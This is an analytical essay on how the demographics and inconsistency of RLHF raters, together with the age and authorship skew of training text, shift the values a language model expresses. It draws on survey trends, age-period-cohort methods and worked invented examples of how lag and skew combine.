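Raters are easier to describe because developers know who they are, and figures have been published for two early groups. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) summarises OpenAI's raters as mainly Filipino and Bangladeshi and typically aged 25 to 34, and Anthropic's as largely white.

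The figures for OpenAI come from a survey of contractors who worked on InstructGPT, the 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors, and 19 replied. Fourteen of them were under 35, and 17 had a university degree. Much of the discussion about young, educated raters is based on this survey.

Anthropic's early raters were noticeably older. In 2022 the company surveyed 115 people it had paid to provoke harmful answers from a model and pick the more harmful of two replies. About a quarter were under 35, and nearly two thirds had a degree.

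Companies chose raters in ways that probably raised the group's level of education. Researchers typically prefer raters with some minimum qualification, according to Lodoen and Orchard, and Anthropic looked for people who wrote well, on the theory that they would also judge well. Companies have also screened raters for agreement. Lodoen and Orchard give agreement rates of 76 percent among OpenAI's raters and 63 percent among Anthropic's. This screening makes labels more reliable when a question has a right answer, but on a moral question it may just remove people who hold different views.

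### Who rates now

Research groups still sometimes publish details of their raters. For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) paid people to choose the better of two images made from the same description. Of these raters, 88.95 percent were between 18 and 40, an age range that covers roughly two in five American adults, and 56 percent were women. They included students, freelancers, artists, teachers and engineers. However, the paper's list of limitations says that information about age was not collected or used during the rating, which makes the age figure less reliable.

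Two other choices narrowed the tastes in HPSv3 further. Before starting work, raters had to agree with a panel of 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair, and Ma and colleagues trained on these pairs only if confidence in the result was at least 95 percent. This filter would have removed most pairs on which younger and older raters disagreed. The raters' ages may therefore matter less than they seem to, and the artists' taste may matter more.

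The raters in a recent Google study were older than the usual description of raters implies. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) used 550 raters, mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom. Young people were underrepresented, since those aged 18 to 34 supplied about 16 percent of the ratings but make up nearly 30 percent of American adults. People aged 55 and over supplied about 22 percent of the ratings. The study used the ratings as a standard for testing models, not to train them.

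| Pool | Task | Age | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Comparing a chatbot's answers | 14 of 19 under 35 | 17 of 19 with a degree |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Provoking and choosing harmful answers | About 25 percent under 35 | Nearly two thirds with a degree |
| Ma and colleagues | Comparing images | 89 percent aged 18–40 | Not given |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | Choosing advice | About 16 percent of ratings from ages 18–34 | Not given |

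A single label such as "young" does not fit all four pools. They differ because companies recruited through different agencies and panels, in different countries and for different tasks.

Large developers have also moved part of the work to experts. As models became better at medicine, law and programming, ordinary crowd workers could no longer tell good answers from subtly wrong ones, so developers began to hire doctors, lawyers and programmers through specialised agencies. These experts almost always have more education than the earlier crowd workers, and practising doctors are rarely under 25. Experts know more than laypeople about dosages, but it's less obvious why an oncologist's view of assisted dying should count for more.

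AI systems do a growing share of the rating. Anthropic, for example, uses Claude to rank possible responses. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that language models increasingly replace human evaluators as judges. They also consider whether preference data will become less important as developers rely on answers that a computer can check, but point out that it remains central to safety training and personalisation.

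An AI rater has no age or university degree, but its judgements still derive from the text, ratings and rules used to train it. Replacing human raters with a model therefore makes demographic skew harder to trace and does not necessarily reduce it. It also shifts influence from a pool of raters to the few people who write the rules.

### Do age and background change the ratings?

Skew among raters, like skew among authors, matters only where the groups disagree, and earlier research found that they sometimes do. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews studies in which people's identities and beliefs affected whether they labelled a text as toxic, and others in which disagreement between raters was systematic rather than random.

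Researchers built two datasets to study such differences among people who rate chatbots. For PRISM, published by Kirk and colleagues in 2024, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and scored the answers. The ranking of the models changed with the mix of people in the sample. But the participants chose their own topics, so some of the difference may come from what they asked rather than how they judged. DICES, which Google researchers released in 2023, avoids this problem because, in one part of it, 123 Americans all rated the safety of the same 350 conversations. Homan and colleagues found that the raters' ethnicity, gender and age affected these ratings, often in combination, as did the seriousness of the harm.

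Taubenfeld and colleagues found much smaller differences. They wrote 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and had ten people choose between them. In one, a manager who fears layoffs as much as the team does asks whether to admit this fear or hide it. One action in each dilemma expresses a trait (empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness or control of one's emotions), and the support rate is the share of ratings that favour this action.

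The support rates were close across age groups. For impulsiveness they ran from 41 to 43 percent, and for assertiveness from 48 to 51 percent. The widest gap was in empathy, where people aged 18 to 34 chose the empathetic action 47 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for people aged 45 to 54. The rates differed by at most 2 points between men and women, and by at most 4 points among raters from England, the United States and elsewhere.

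If a developer replaced this pool with one that matched the ages in the InstructGPT survey, the share of people under 35 would rise from about 16 to 74 percent. People under 35 differ from everyone else by about 5 points on empathy, so the pool's average would rise by 0.58 × 5, or about 3 points. The other traits would change less. An effect this small would be hard to notice in a finished model.

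This finding may not generalise, because the dilemmas concern friends, colleagues and money, and the age groups might be much further apart on religion or gender. Taubenfeld and colleagues did not report education, so their results do not test the "educated" half of the "young and educated" claim, which has better support. The averages can also hide disagreement. If young raters all favoured empathy in one dilemma and never in another, and old raters did the reverse, both groups would have a support rate of 50 percent despite disagreeing on both dilemmas. Ruling this out would require comparing the groups on each dilemma, but with ten raters per dilemma, often only one or two would be young.

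A modest gap can also matter more than an average suggests, because developers often reduce many ratings to a single majority label. Suppose 60 percent of people under 35 prefer an answer and 40 percent of older people do. The answer wins with 55 percent of the votes in a pool where 74 percent are under 35, but loses with 46 percent in a pool with the ages of the American public. A model trained on the label alone would learn opposite preferences from the two pools, and it wouldn't learn that either vote was close.

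The findings from PRISM, DICES and the dilemmas are compatible. Background seems to make little difference to ordinary advice and more to judgements of harm and offence. The evidence on harm and offence is more relevant to a model's values on contested questions, but most published rater pools are too small or too poorly described to show how large the effect of background is.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

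A rating may also not reflect a stable opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where one person gave identical answers to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, a survey research term for answers people give when they have no opinion, for instance about a greeting. They classified another 14, including most of the cases that touched on values, as preferences the rater had made up on the spot. For example, a neutral answer about a celebrity can seem balanced to a rater one day and evasive the next.

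In the PluriHarms dataset, people rated prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, so their errors did not cancel out. Age, gender, ideology and other traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid it by hiring raters with different traits.

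These results do not show that 18.6 percent of the original labels were wrong. A rater who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 will look consistent, so removing inconsistent raters may partly mean keeping strict ones. The measure of consistency is also rough because it relied on only seven pairs of similar prompts. In four of those pairs, one prompt really was more harmful than the other, so some difference in scores was appropriate. On the three pairs that meant the same thing, raters were consistent 71 percent of the time, and 17 percent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. Ghafouri and colleagues say they do not know whether removing inconsistent raters would lead to a better model.

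The choice of which raters to count as reliable, which a developer might regard as routine cleaning, still moved the average harm score by more than most of the demographic gaps reported for advice, though the comparison is loose because the scales differ. Even a pool that matched the public perfectly in age and education could produce quite different values depending on how the developer cleaned its ratings.

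Raters' working conditions might also matter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who spend hours reading distressing material may begin to prefer different answers, perhaps warmer and more reassuring ones. They have not tested this, and most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, not from people who compare chatbot answers. They are right, though, that averaging over many raters removes errors that differ from person to person but leaves any error the raters share, whether it comes from fatigue, age or education. If the ratings of 100 people have a correlation of 0.1 for reasons unrelated to the answers, their average is about as precise as that of nine independent raters.

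### Old ratings in new models

Human ratings are expensive, so developers and researchers reuse them. For example, HPSv3, a 2025 model whose training data is public, was trained on 1.52 million image comparisons, of which 720,000 came from HPDv2, Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward, three datasets published in 2023. Nearly half of the human choices it was trained on were therefore at least about two years old when it came out.

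HPSv3 is a preference model, a program that learns from human choices and then scores new images without any people involved. Ma and colleagues used it to train an image generator to produce images that scored well. A choice that a rater made in 2023 can therefore still affect pictures made in 2027, even if the rater has since changed their mind.

Some evidence suggests that old ratings predict new ones less well. When Ma and colleagues trained their model only on HPDv2, it predicted 66.6 percent of the choices in their newer test set, while the version trained on the full data predicted 76.9 percent. But the newer set contains photographs and pictures from better generators that the raters of 2023 never saw, so the gap isn't clear evidence that taste changed.

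The ratings used to train language models can also go out of date. They are usually newer than web text. A comparison from 2023 is about three years old today, while the average page in a corpus may well be older. But a rating from 2023 also compares answers from 2023 models, and it records what people then expected from a chatbot as well as what they believed. As with old text, an old opinion in a rating is a problem only where people have since changed their minds.

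### What laboratories don't publish

The InstructGPT survey and Anthropic's figures from 2022 are still the standard references for who rates commercial chatbots, and little has come out since. There appears to be no current public breakdown of raters' age and education for any leading model. Companies also generally don't say how many of a model's ratings came from crowd workers, experts and other AI systems, or how old those ratings were.

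According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, public datasets often include the time of each rating but do not reliably identify the rater. The datasets also usually omit the rater's workload, breaks and what they had read beforehand. Without an identifier, a researcher can't tell whether a thousand ratings came from a thousand people or from ten, or check whether anyone contradicted themselves.

A list of raters' ages would not show how many ratings each age group supplied. If a fifth of the raters work full time and the others log in once a month, that fifth supplies most of the ratings, just as a few people write most of the posts on a forum. A useful disclosure would count ratings by group, as Taubenfeld and colleagues did, and include the raters' instructions and the comparisons that the developer discarded because the raters disagreed.

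## How fast do people's values change, and which groups move first?

Old text distorts a model's values more when opinion changes quickly, and unrepresentative authors or raters distort them more when groups disagree widely. Surveys that have asked the public the same questions for decades measure both the change and the disagreement. The main American ones are the General Social Survey (GSS), which the research organisation NORC has run since 1972, and the polls of Gallup and Pew Research Center. Researchers have begun to use trends in such surveys to work out which year's values a model expresses.

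### Four topics at different speeds

Acceptance of same-sex relationships is the standard example of rapid change. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) used General Social Survey answers from 39,772 people. The share who said that sex between two adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8 percent in 1973 to only 13.6 percent in 1990, then to 58.3 percent in 2018. Demo Memo (2022), a blog on population statistics, gives 61 percent for 2021.

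Support for same-sex marriage in the US stopped rising soon afterwards. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that 27 percent of Americans supported legal same-sex marriage in 1996, 71 percent in 2022 and 2023, and 65 percent in May 2026. Most of the fall came from Republicans, whose support dropped from 55 to 37 percent, while Democrats stayed at 87 percent. Older opinions are therefore not always more conservative. A model that matched public opinion in 2022 would now overstate support by six points.

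Opinion on immigration has reversed more than once. Gallup (2026) has asked people since 1965 whether they want immigration kept at its present level, increased or decreased. The share who wanted a decrease fell from 65 percent in June 1995 to 28 percent in 2020, rose to 55 percent by June 2024, and fell back to 30 percent a year later. It was 29 percent in June 2026. Among Republicans, it fell from 88 to 48 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

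Some of that swing probably reflects events more than changes in values. People answer by comparing the level of immigration they want with the present level, and illegal immigration had fallen sharply by 2025. Someone who wanted less immigration in 2024, and got it, could choose "present level" a year later without changing their values. Fortune likewise attributes much of the Republican shift to support for the Trump administration's strict enforcement.

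Answers to Gallup's other questions fit this reading. Support for hiring significantly more border agents, which also depends on current conditions, fell from 76 to 49 percent between 2024 and 2026. Views on fixed policies moved much less. Support for deporting everyone living in the country illegally fell from 47 to 39 percent, and support for giving them a chance of citizenship rose from 70 to 75 percent.

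The size of the swing also depends on the pollster. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Most Americans Disagree with Trump and the Republican Base on Immigration Policies* covers only legal immigration. The share who wanted the same level or more rose from 66 percent in 2024 to 77 percent in 2025. The share who did not therefore fell by 11 points, less than half the drop in Gallup's poll. Stanford Public Pulse's *Legal Immigration* notes that results on this topic vary somewhat even between polls with similar questions.

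Pollsters began asking about transgender people more recently, and opinion has mostly moved towards restriction. In Pew surveys reported by Deseret News, the share of Americans who said that sex at birth determines a person's gender rose from 54 percent in 2017 to 60 percent in 2022. It was 67 percent by November 2025 (Hartig, 2026, *Most Americans are uncomfortable with transgender athletes on sports teams*).

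Views on policy moved the same way. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more supportive of restrictions for trans people* (2025) reports that support for banning gender-transition care for minors rose by 10 points between 2022 and 2025, to 56 percent. Support for protecting trans people from discrimination fell by 8 points, also to 56 percent, so many Americans must favour both. Unlike the fall in support for same-sex marriage, this shift took place in both parties. Support for the ban rose from 72 to 79 percent among Republicans and from 26 to 35 percent among Democrats.

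The share of Americans who think abortion should be legal in all or most cases was 60 percent in both 1995 and January 2026, according to *Public Opinion on Abortion* (Mitchell, 2026). In between, it fell as low as 47 percent in 2009 and rose as high as 63 percent in 2024. Part of this movement may come from changes in method, since the figures up to 2006 come from pollsters other than Pew, which switched from telephone to online surveys in 2019.

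Gallup words its question differently from Pew, offering "legal only in a few circumstances" as a middle option, and its results have moved more. In 2021, 45 percent wanted abortion to be legal in all or most circumstances (Gallup, 2026). That rose to 53 percent in May 2022, just after the leak of the Supreme Court's draft decision to end the constitutional right to abortion, and was 48 percent in 2026, according to *Dobbs' Lasting Impact on Abortion* (Hogenboom-Jones, 2026). Pew's figure rose by only 3 points between 2021 and the summer of 2022.

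Dividing each change by the number of years gives these speeds:

| Question | Source | Years | Share (%) | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex relations not wrong at all | Kranjac and Wagmiller | 1973–1990 | 11.8 to 13.6 | +0.1 |
| | | 1990–2018 | 13.6 to 58.3 | +1.6 |
| Same-sex marriage should be legal | Gallup | 1996–2022 | 27 to 71 | +1.7 |
| | | 2023–2026 | 71 to 65 | −2.0 |
| Immigration should decrease | Gallup | 1995–2020 | 65 to 28 | −1.5 |
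| | | 2020–2024 | 28 to 55 | +6.8 |
| | | 2024–2026 | 55 to 29 | −13.0 |
| Sex at birth determines gender | Deseret News, Hartig | 2017–2025 | 54 to 67 | +1.6 |
| Changing one's gender is morally acceptable | Gallup | 2021–2026 | 46 to 38 | −1.6 |
| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases | Mitchell | 1995–2026 | 60 to 60 | 0 |
| | | 2009–2024 | 47 to 63 | +1.1 |

Estimates of how fast values change are unreliable over short periods. Gallup's polls of about 1,000 people have a margin of error of 4 points, so a measured fall of 6 points could be a real fall of 3 or of 9.

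Most opinions change more slowly than the fast-changing ones in the table. In *Do People Get More Conservative With Age?*, Downey combined 53 GSS questions into one scale of conservative answers. The average fell by 16.4 points between 1972 and 2024, or about 0.3 points a year.

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) compares 10,360 pairs of surveys, each with the same question in the same country in an older and a newer year. It measures the change in answers as a Wasserstein distance scaled from 0 to 1. On a yes-or-no question, a distance of 0.10 means that a net 10 percent of people switched sides. Answers moved by 0.03 or less in a quarter of the pairs, by 0.03 to 0.10 in about half, by 0.10 to 0.20 in 18 percent, and by more than 0.20 in 4 percent. One of the largest shifts was in Bangladesh, where the share who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70 percent in 1996 to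 39 percent in 2018. The time between the two surveys varies from a few years to a few decades, so these distances don't show how fast values changed.

### Replacing people or changing their minds

Kranjac and Wagmiller wanted to know how much of the rise in acceptance of same-sex relationships came from cohort replacement (the turnover of generations) and how much from living people changing their minds. They used a method devised by the sociologist Glen Firebaugh:

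1. They fitted a straight-line model that predicts a person's answer from the year of the survey and the person's year of birth.
2. They multiplied the effect of the survey year (0.60 points per year) by the 45 years from 1973 to 2018. This gave 27 points of change within generations.
3. They multiplied the effect of the birth year (0.42 points per year) by the shift in the average adult's year of birth, about 41 years. This gave 17 points of cohort replacement.

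Together these account for about 45 of the 47 points by which acceptance rose. The small remainder arises because opinion did not really change in a straight line. Splitting the years into three periods shows how uneven the change was:

| Period | Total change (points) | Within generations | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +3.5 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +16.9 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
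| 2002–2018 | +26.6 | +21.0 | +8.2 |

The replacement of older generations by younger ones added between 0.3 and 0.5 points a year throughout. Change within generations went from −0.3 to +1.3 points a year, so nearly all of the acceleration came from people changing their views.

Generational replacement is also slow, because only one or two adults in every hundred die or come of age in a year. Even if everyone who died held one view and every newcomer held the opposite one, the average could move by only a point or two a year. The 25-point drop in the share of Americans wanting less immigration between 2024 and 2025 must therefore have come almost entirely from people who changed their answer.

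For most topics, however, generational replacement accounts for more of the change than people changing their minds. Of the 16.4-point change on Downey's scale, 11.8 points came from replacement and 4.6 from changed minds. *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* also supports this pattern. It examined 183 GSS questions that the same respondents had answered several times between 2006 and 2014, and the answers looked somewhat more like settled views with temporary fluctuations than like people updating their beliefs. Kranjac and Wagmiller note that attitudes towards gay and lesbian people were an important exception.

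Each respondent took part for only about four of those years, which may be too short to detect slow changes. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used six surveys that had followed people for much longer. It argues that early experience has a lasting effect on people's views, but that those views can still change after major life events.

### Age, period and cohort

Any split of this kind depends on an assumption about ageing. *Mental health over the life course* quotes a conversation that shows the difficulty. A senior worker feels tired and blames getting old, which would be an age effect. A junior colleague suggests stress from a bad year for business, which would be a period effect. When the colleague admits to being exhausted too, the senior worker complains that young people these days are quick to whine, which would be a cohort effect.

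Statistics cannot fully separate the three because a person's year of birth is always the survey year minus their age. Suppose that opinion depends on all of them in a straight line:

opinion = *a* × age + *p* × survey year + *c* × birth year

Adding any number *s* to *a* and *c* and subtracting it from *p* changes each prediction by *s* × (age − survey year + birth year), which is always zero. The predictions stay the same, so no amount of survey data can show which values of *a*, *p* and *c* are right. *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* gives the general proof. *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) adds that a more sophisticated statistical model has the same problem as long as it treats the three effects as separate and additive.

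Kranjac and Wagmiller's results fit more than one explanation. Their model has no age term, which is the same as setting *a* to zero, with *p* at 0.60 and *c* at 0.42. Choosing *s* = −0.42 gives an equally good fit, with *a* at −0.42, *p* at 1.02 and *c* at zero. In this second version, generations do not differ. Everyone becomes more accepting by about one point a year as the times change, but growing older reduces that gain by about 0.4 points a year.

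The two versions fit the past equally well but lead to different forecasts. If the influence of the times stopped tomorrow, acceptance in the first version would keep rising by roughly 0.4 points a year as more accepting generations replaced less accepting ones. In the second, today's young people would become less accepting as they aged, and the average would not change as long as the mix of ages stayed the same.

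Researchers therefore bring in an assumption from outside the data, often that people form their views early and largely keep them, so differences between age groups come mostly from birth year. *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses* (2009) applies this assumption to American party loyalty in 2006, when young and old adults leaned more towards the Democrats than the middle-aged did. If voters choose a party between the ages of about 15 and 25, the popularity of the president during those years could explain the pattern. But the same figures would fit if people start out as Democrats, move to the Republicans in middle age and later return.

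The problem affects only straight-line trends. Surveys can still reveal bends and sudden jumps, and a jump in one year among people of all ages is good evidence of a period effect.

The old saying that people become more conservative with age shows how easily the three effects get mixed up. In every decade of the GSS, older people gave more conservative answers than younger ones. Yet when Downey followed each birth year through time, its answers became slightly more liberal, by 0.8 points a decade. His model has no term for age, so ageing could still make people more conservative if social change over the same years had a larger liberal effect.

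People's descriptions of themselves show a different pattern. In a GSS analysis by Peltzman (2019), reported by Chicago Booth, the average American was more likely to identify as liberal at 25 and as conservative 20 years later. Both findings can be true, because in a country that is growing more liberal, someone whose opinions stay the same will end up to the right of most people and may start calling themselves conservative.

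### Groups that move apart

National averages also hide large differences between groups. These are the most recent figures for four questions:

| Answer (%) | Youngest / oldest | Graduates / high school or less | Women / men | Democrats / Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration should increase (Gallup) | 38 / 23 | 44 / 23 | 33 / 29 | 47 / 10 |
| Abortion is morally acceptable (Gallup) | 68 / 37 | 62 / 38 | 56 / 39 | 73 / 18 |
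| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases (Mitchell) | 66 / 57 | 65 / 54 | 64 / 55 | 84 / 36 |
| Uncomfortable with trans athletes on teams that don't match their birth sex (Hartig) | 60 / 80 | Not given | 69 / 77 | 55 / 91 |

Party divides people far more than anything else in the table. Education divides them about as much as age does. Graduates and people with a high school education or less are 21 points apart on raising immigration, while the youngest and oldest adults are 15 points apart. On the morality of abortion, the age gap is wider than the education gap.

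The parties have also been moving apart. The gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether abortion should be legal doubled from 24 points in 2007 to 48 points in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal* (2026). National support for legal abortion rose by only 8 points in that time. Gallup measured a gap of 41 points in 2024, tying the record, on whether gay and lesbian relations are morally acceptable. By 2026 the gap was 46 points, with 81 percent of Democrats and 35 percent of Republicans saying yes. It can therefore matter a great deal whose opinions a model learns, even on a topic that looks settled on average.

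It is less clear whether young men and young women are moving apart. After the 2024 election, the Democratic data scientist David Shor argued that young people might become the most conservative generation in 50 or 60 years. He pointed out that white men aged 20 had been less likely to support Kamala Harris than white men aged 75 (AllSides, 2025). This comparison covers only white men, and votes depend on the candidates and the economy as well as on values.

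On the issues in the table, young adults as a whole are still the most liberal age group. This is evidence against a general turn to the right, but it does not rule out a split between young men and young women. For example, if 57 percent of young men supported legal abortion, the same share as among people over 65, about 75 percent of young women would have to support it to produce the average of 66 percent for all adults under 30. That would be a gap of 18 points. Published tables usually give results by age or by sex but not by both together, so readers cannot use them to confirm or rule out a gap of that size.

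The figures for all ages suggest that any such gap depends on the topic. Women and men are equally likely to call immigration a good thing for the country (73 percent). On the legality of abortion, they are 17 points apart in Gallup's poll and 9 points apart in Pew's. Hogenboom-Jones describes Gallup's gap as unusually wide and links it to the Supreme Court's ruling, which affected women's views more than men's. A gap that one event opened in one country is weak evidence of a worldwide split between the sexes.

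Jackson and Medvedev (2024), as summarised by Daryani and colleagues, found that countries' values have also diverged worldwide over the past four decades, even though modernisation might be expected to make them more similar. Individualism, for example, has risen in nearly every society studied, but at very different speeds. Several former Soviet states moved back towards traditional values after their economies collapsed in the early 1990s.

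Daryani and colleagues used the World Values Survey to track 40 countries from about 1999 to 2023. They placed each country on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. They then divided the straight-line distance between a country's first and last positions by the full length of its path. The result is 1 for a country that moved in one direction throughout and close to 0 for one that ended near where it started.

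Four countries had hardly moved, ten had moved consistently in one direction and seven appeared to have reversed. The other 19 were too uncertain to classify, partly because each country had only three or four surveys, which makes it hard to tell a continuing trend from one that has already reversed.

### Do the young show where everyone is heading?

A corpus with many young authors might partly make up for the age of its text if young adults' opinions predict those the whole public will hold later. On same-sex marriage, they were a good predictor for about two decades. According to Pew figures reported by The Society Pages, a sociology website, support among Millennials, born after 1980, rose from 51 percent in 2003 to 70 percent in 2013. Gallup found 71 percent support among all adults in 2022, about nine years after Millennials had reached a similar level.

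Over the same ten years, support among people born between 1928 and 1945 rose from 17 to 31 percent, but the gap between them and Millennials widened. Young people's views predicted the later national average because all generations were moving in the same direction and the least supportive one was gradually dying out.

The same method would have failed on nearly the same topic a generation earlier. Younger adults in the 1970s were already more accepting of same-sex relationships than their elders, but Kranjac and Wagmiller found that existing generations became less accepting over time, which cancelled almost all of the gain from younger generations replacing older ones. A forecast of steady progress based on the young adults of 1973 would have been wrong for about 18 years. Public acceptance did eventually rise, but the rise began only when people of all ages started to change their minds.

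Opinion on transgender questions currently follows a pattern more like that of the 1970s. Adults under 30 are the age group least uncomfortable with trans athletes playing on teams that don't match their birth sex, but the public has been moving away from their view. The share of adults who want trans athletes to compete according to their birth sex rose from 58 percent in 2022 to 66 percent in 2025.

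Young people's views can also shift quickly. In April 2024, Pew Research Center found that 76 percent of adults under 30 thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases. By January 2026 that share had fallen 10 points to 66 percent, while the share among all adults had fallen 3 points, so young adults had moved closer to their elders on this question.

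## What happens when lag and skew act together?

Most pretraining text is both old and unrepresentative, so temporal lag and demographic skew affect the same answers. The two errors add up on some questions and cancel on others, making the model look accurate. If a model reported the average opinion in its training text, a short calculation would give the combined error. Real models don't do exactly this, but the calculation shows what the error depends on.

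### Deriving the error

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether the law should allow some practice, and divide the public into groups. Each group has four numbers:

- *p*, its share of the population
- *q*, its share of the authors, counted by how much they write
- *v*, the percentage of the group that supports the practice today
- *r*, the yearly change in that percentage, which is negative if support is falling

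Let *A* be the average age of the text in years. The error then follows in four steps:

1. Public support today is the sum of *p* × *v* over all the groups.
2. A group whose support changes by *r* points a year stood at *v* − *A* × *r* when it wrote its average text.
3. Average support in the text is therefore the sum of *q* × (*v* − *A* × *r*).
4. Subtracting public support from this figure gives the model's error:

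error = sum of (*q* − *p*) × *v* − *A* × sum of *q* × *r*

The part with (*q* − *p*) is the skew, and the part with *A* is the lag. A positive error means the model is more supportive than the public.

Demographers have long used this kind of arithmetic. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to explain why two populations have different death rates (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025, *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*). One town may have more deaths per thousand people than another because its residents are older, or because people of the same age die more often there. Kitagawa's method calculates how much of the difference comes from each cause. Here the authors and the public take the place of the two towns, and support for the practice takes the place of deaths.

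The formula assumes that opinion moves in a straight line, because only then is the average age of the text enough to work out the lag. After a sudden change, the lag error depends on how much of the text is older than the change. If support jumped by 10 points two years ago and 90 percent of the text is older than that, the error is 9 points, whether the text is 4 or 12 years old on average. The straight-line assumption also fails for very old books. If support is at 60 percent and rising by 1 point a year, the formula implies that support was minus 60 percent 120 years ago, so it makes sense to leave such books out of *A*.

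It also assumes that the mix of authors is the same every year and that the authors in a group think like the rest of the group. The last assumption is doubtful wherever people with strong opinions write the most.

### Three invented cases

The numbers in these cases are invented. The text is 6 years old on average, and young people make up 30 percent of the public but 60 percent of the authors.

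In the first case, support is 80 percent among the young and 60 percent among the old, and both figures are rising by 1 point a year. Skew adds 0.3 × 80 − 0.3 × 60, or 6 points, and lag subtracts 6 × 1, also 6 points, so the model matches the public's 66 percent. But in the text, support is 74 percent among the young and 54 percent among the old, which is 6 points too low for each group. If support had been falling by 1 point a year instead, the two errors would have added up to 12 points.

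In the second case, both groups stand at 60 percent, but the young have fallen by 2 points a year while the old have stayed the same. Skew is zero because the groups now agree. The text still records the young at 72 percent, so the model's figure is too high by 0.6 × 12, or 7.2 points.

The third case concerns only young people, and both the population and the authors are half women and half men. Support is 80 percent among the women and rising by 2 points a year, and 40 percent among the men and falling by 2. The average is 60 percent both today and in the text. But in the text, support is 68 percent among the women and 52 percent among the men, a gap of 16 points instead of today's 40.

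| Invented case | Public today (%) | Average in the text (%) | Skew | Lag | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young and old both rising | 66 | 66 | +6 | −6 | 0 |
| Young falling, old steady | 60 | 67.2 | 0 | +7.2 | +7.2 |
| Young women rising, young men falling | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero for skew in the middle row is a little misleading. If the authors had matched the public, the young would have written only 30 percent of the text and the error would have been 3.6 points, half its actual size. The other half requires both old text and unrepresentative authors. The formula counts it as lag because it compares the groups at today's levels of support. Comparing them at the levels in the text, where they are 12 points apart, gives 3.6 points of skew and 3.6 of lag. Kitagawa's two-part method averages the two approaches and gives 1.8 points of skew and 5.4 of lag.

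Kitagawa also had a three-part version that reports the shared part separately. *A new method to attribute differences in total deaths between groups* discusses the same difficulty in studies of mortality, where how much of a difference each cause seems to explain depends on how the shared parts are assigned. The total error is the same however it is divided, but the percentage attributed to skew depends on the method.

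The mix of authors in each year also matters in the middle case. Suppose young people's text is 3 years old on average and older people's is 10.5. The whole corpus still averages 6 years old, but the error falls to 3.6 points because young people, the only group that has changed its mind, wrote most of the recent text.

In the third case, the average is right only because women and men wrote equal amounts. If men wrote two thirds of the text, skew would be −6.7 points and lag +4, and the model would be 2.7 points too low.

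An overall score can even improve while differences between groups mostly disappear. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small models on survey answers from 14 countries and had them answer as people from those countries. Training brought the models' answers 1.7 to 11.9 points closer to those of real respondents on a 100-point scale. But on a similar scale of how much answers differed between countries, every trained model scored below 11, while real people scored 37.9.

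### No single correction suits every question

A developer could give each group its population share of the text, use only new text, or do both. Applied to the invented cases, these corrections give:

| Invented case | No correction | Authors match the public | Only new text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young and old both rising (error) | 0 | −6 | +6 | 0 |
| Young falling, old steady (error) | +7.2 | +3.6 | 0 | 0 |
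| Young women and men moving apart (gap, really 40) | 16 | 16 | 40 | 40 |

In the top row, the two errors offset each other, so correcting only one makes the overall answer worse. A developer who checked only the public average might conclude that balancing the authors had been a mistake. In the bottom row, balancing the authors changes nothing because women and men already write equal amounts.

Shifting every answer a fixed amount in the liberal direction to make up for old text would be even worse. It would help where opinion has become more liberal and the authors are representative, but it would increase the error wherever opinion has become more conservative, as it has in America on transgender issues.

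### Why one survey score can't separate the causes

Skew and lag can produce the same error against today's survey. A model that is 6 points too supportive might have learned from new text with too many young authors. It might equally have learned from representative authors whose text is 6 years old, on a topic where support has been falling by 1 point a year.

Comparing the model with surveys from several years doesn't solve this. If all groups are changing at the same rate, the model will match the public of a certain number of years ago:

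apparent lag = *A* − skew / *r*

Suppose that the text is 6 years old and skew adds 6 points to support. The model seems up to date on a question where support rises by 1 point a year, 12 years out of date where support falls by 1 point a year, and 14 years ahead of the public where support rises by only 0.3 points a year. In the last case, the newest survey would fit best because no future survey exists, and a researcher could easily take this as evidence that the text was recent.

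Liu, Kaneko and Chu found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the newest of three survey waves best. They suggested that present-day raters or the growth of newer web text might be responsible, but tested neither explanation. Older text could produce the same result if its authors' values were ahead of the public's at the time.

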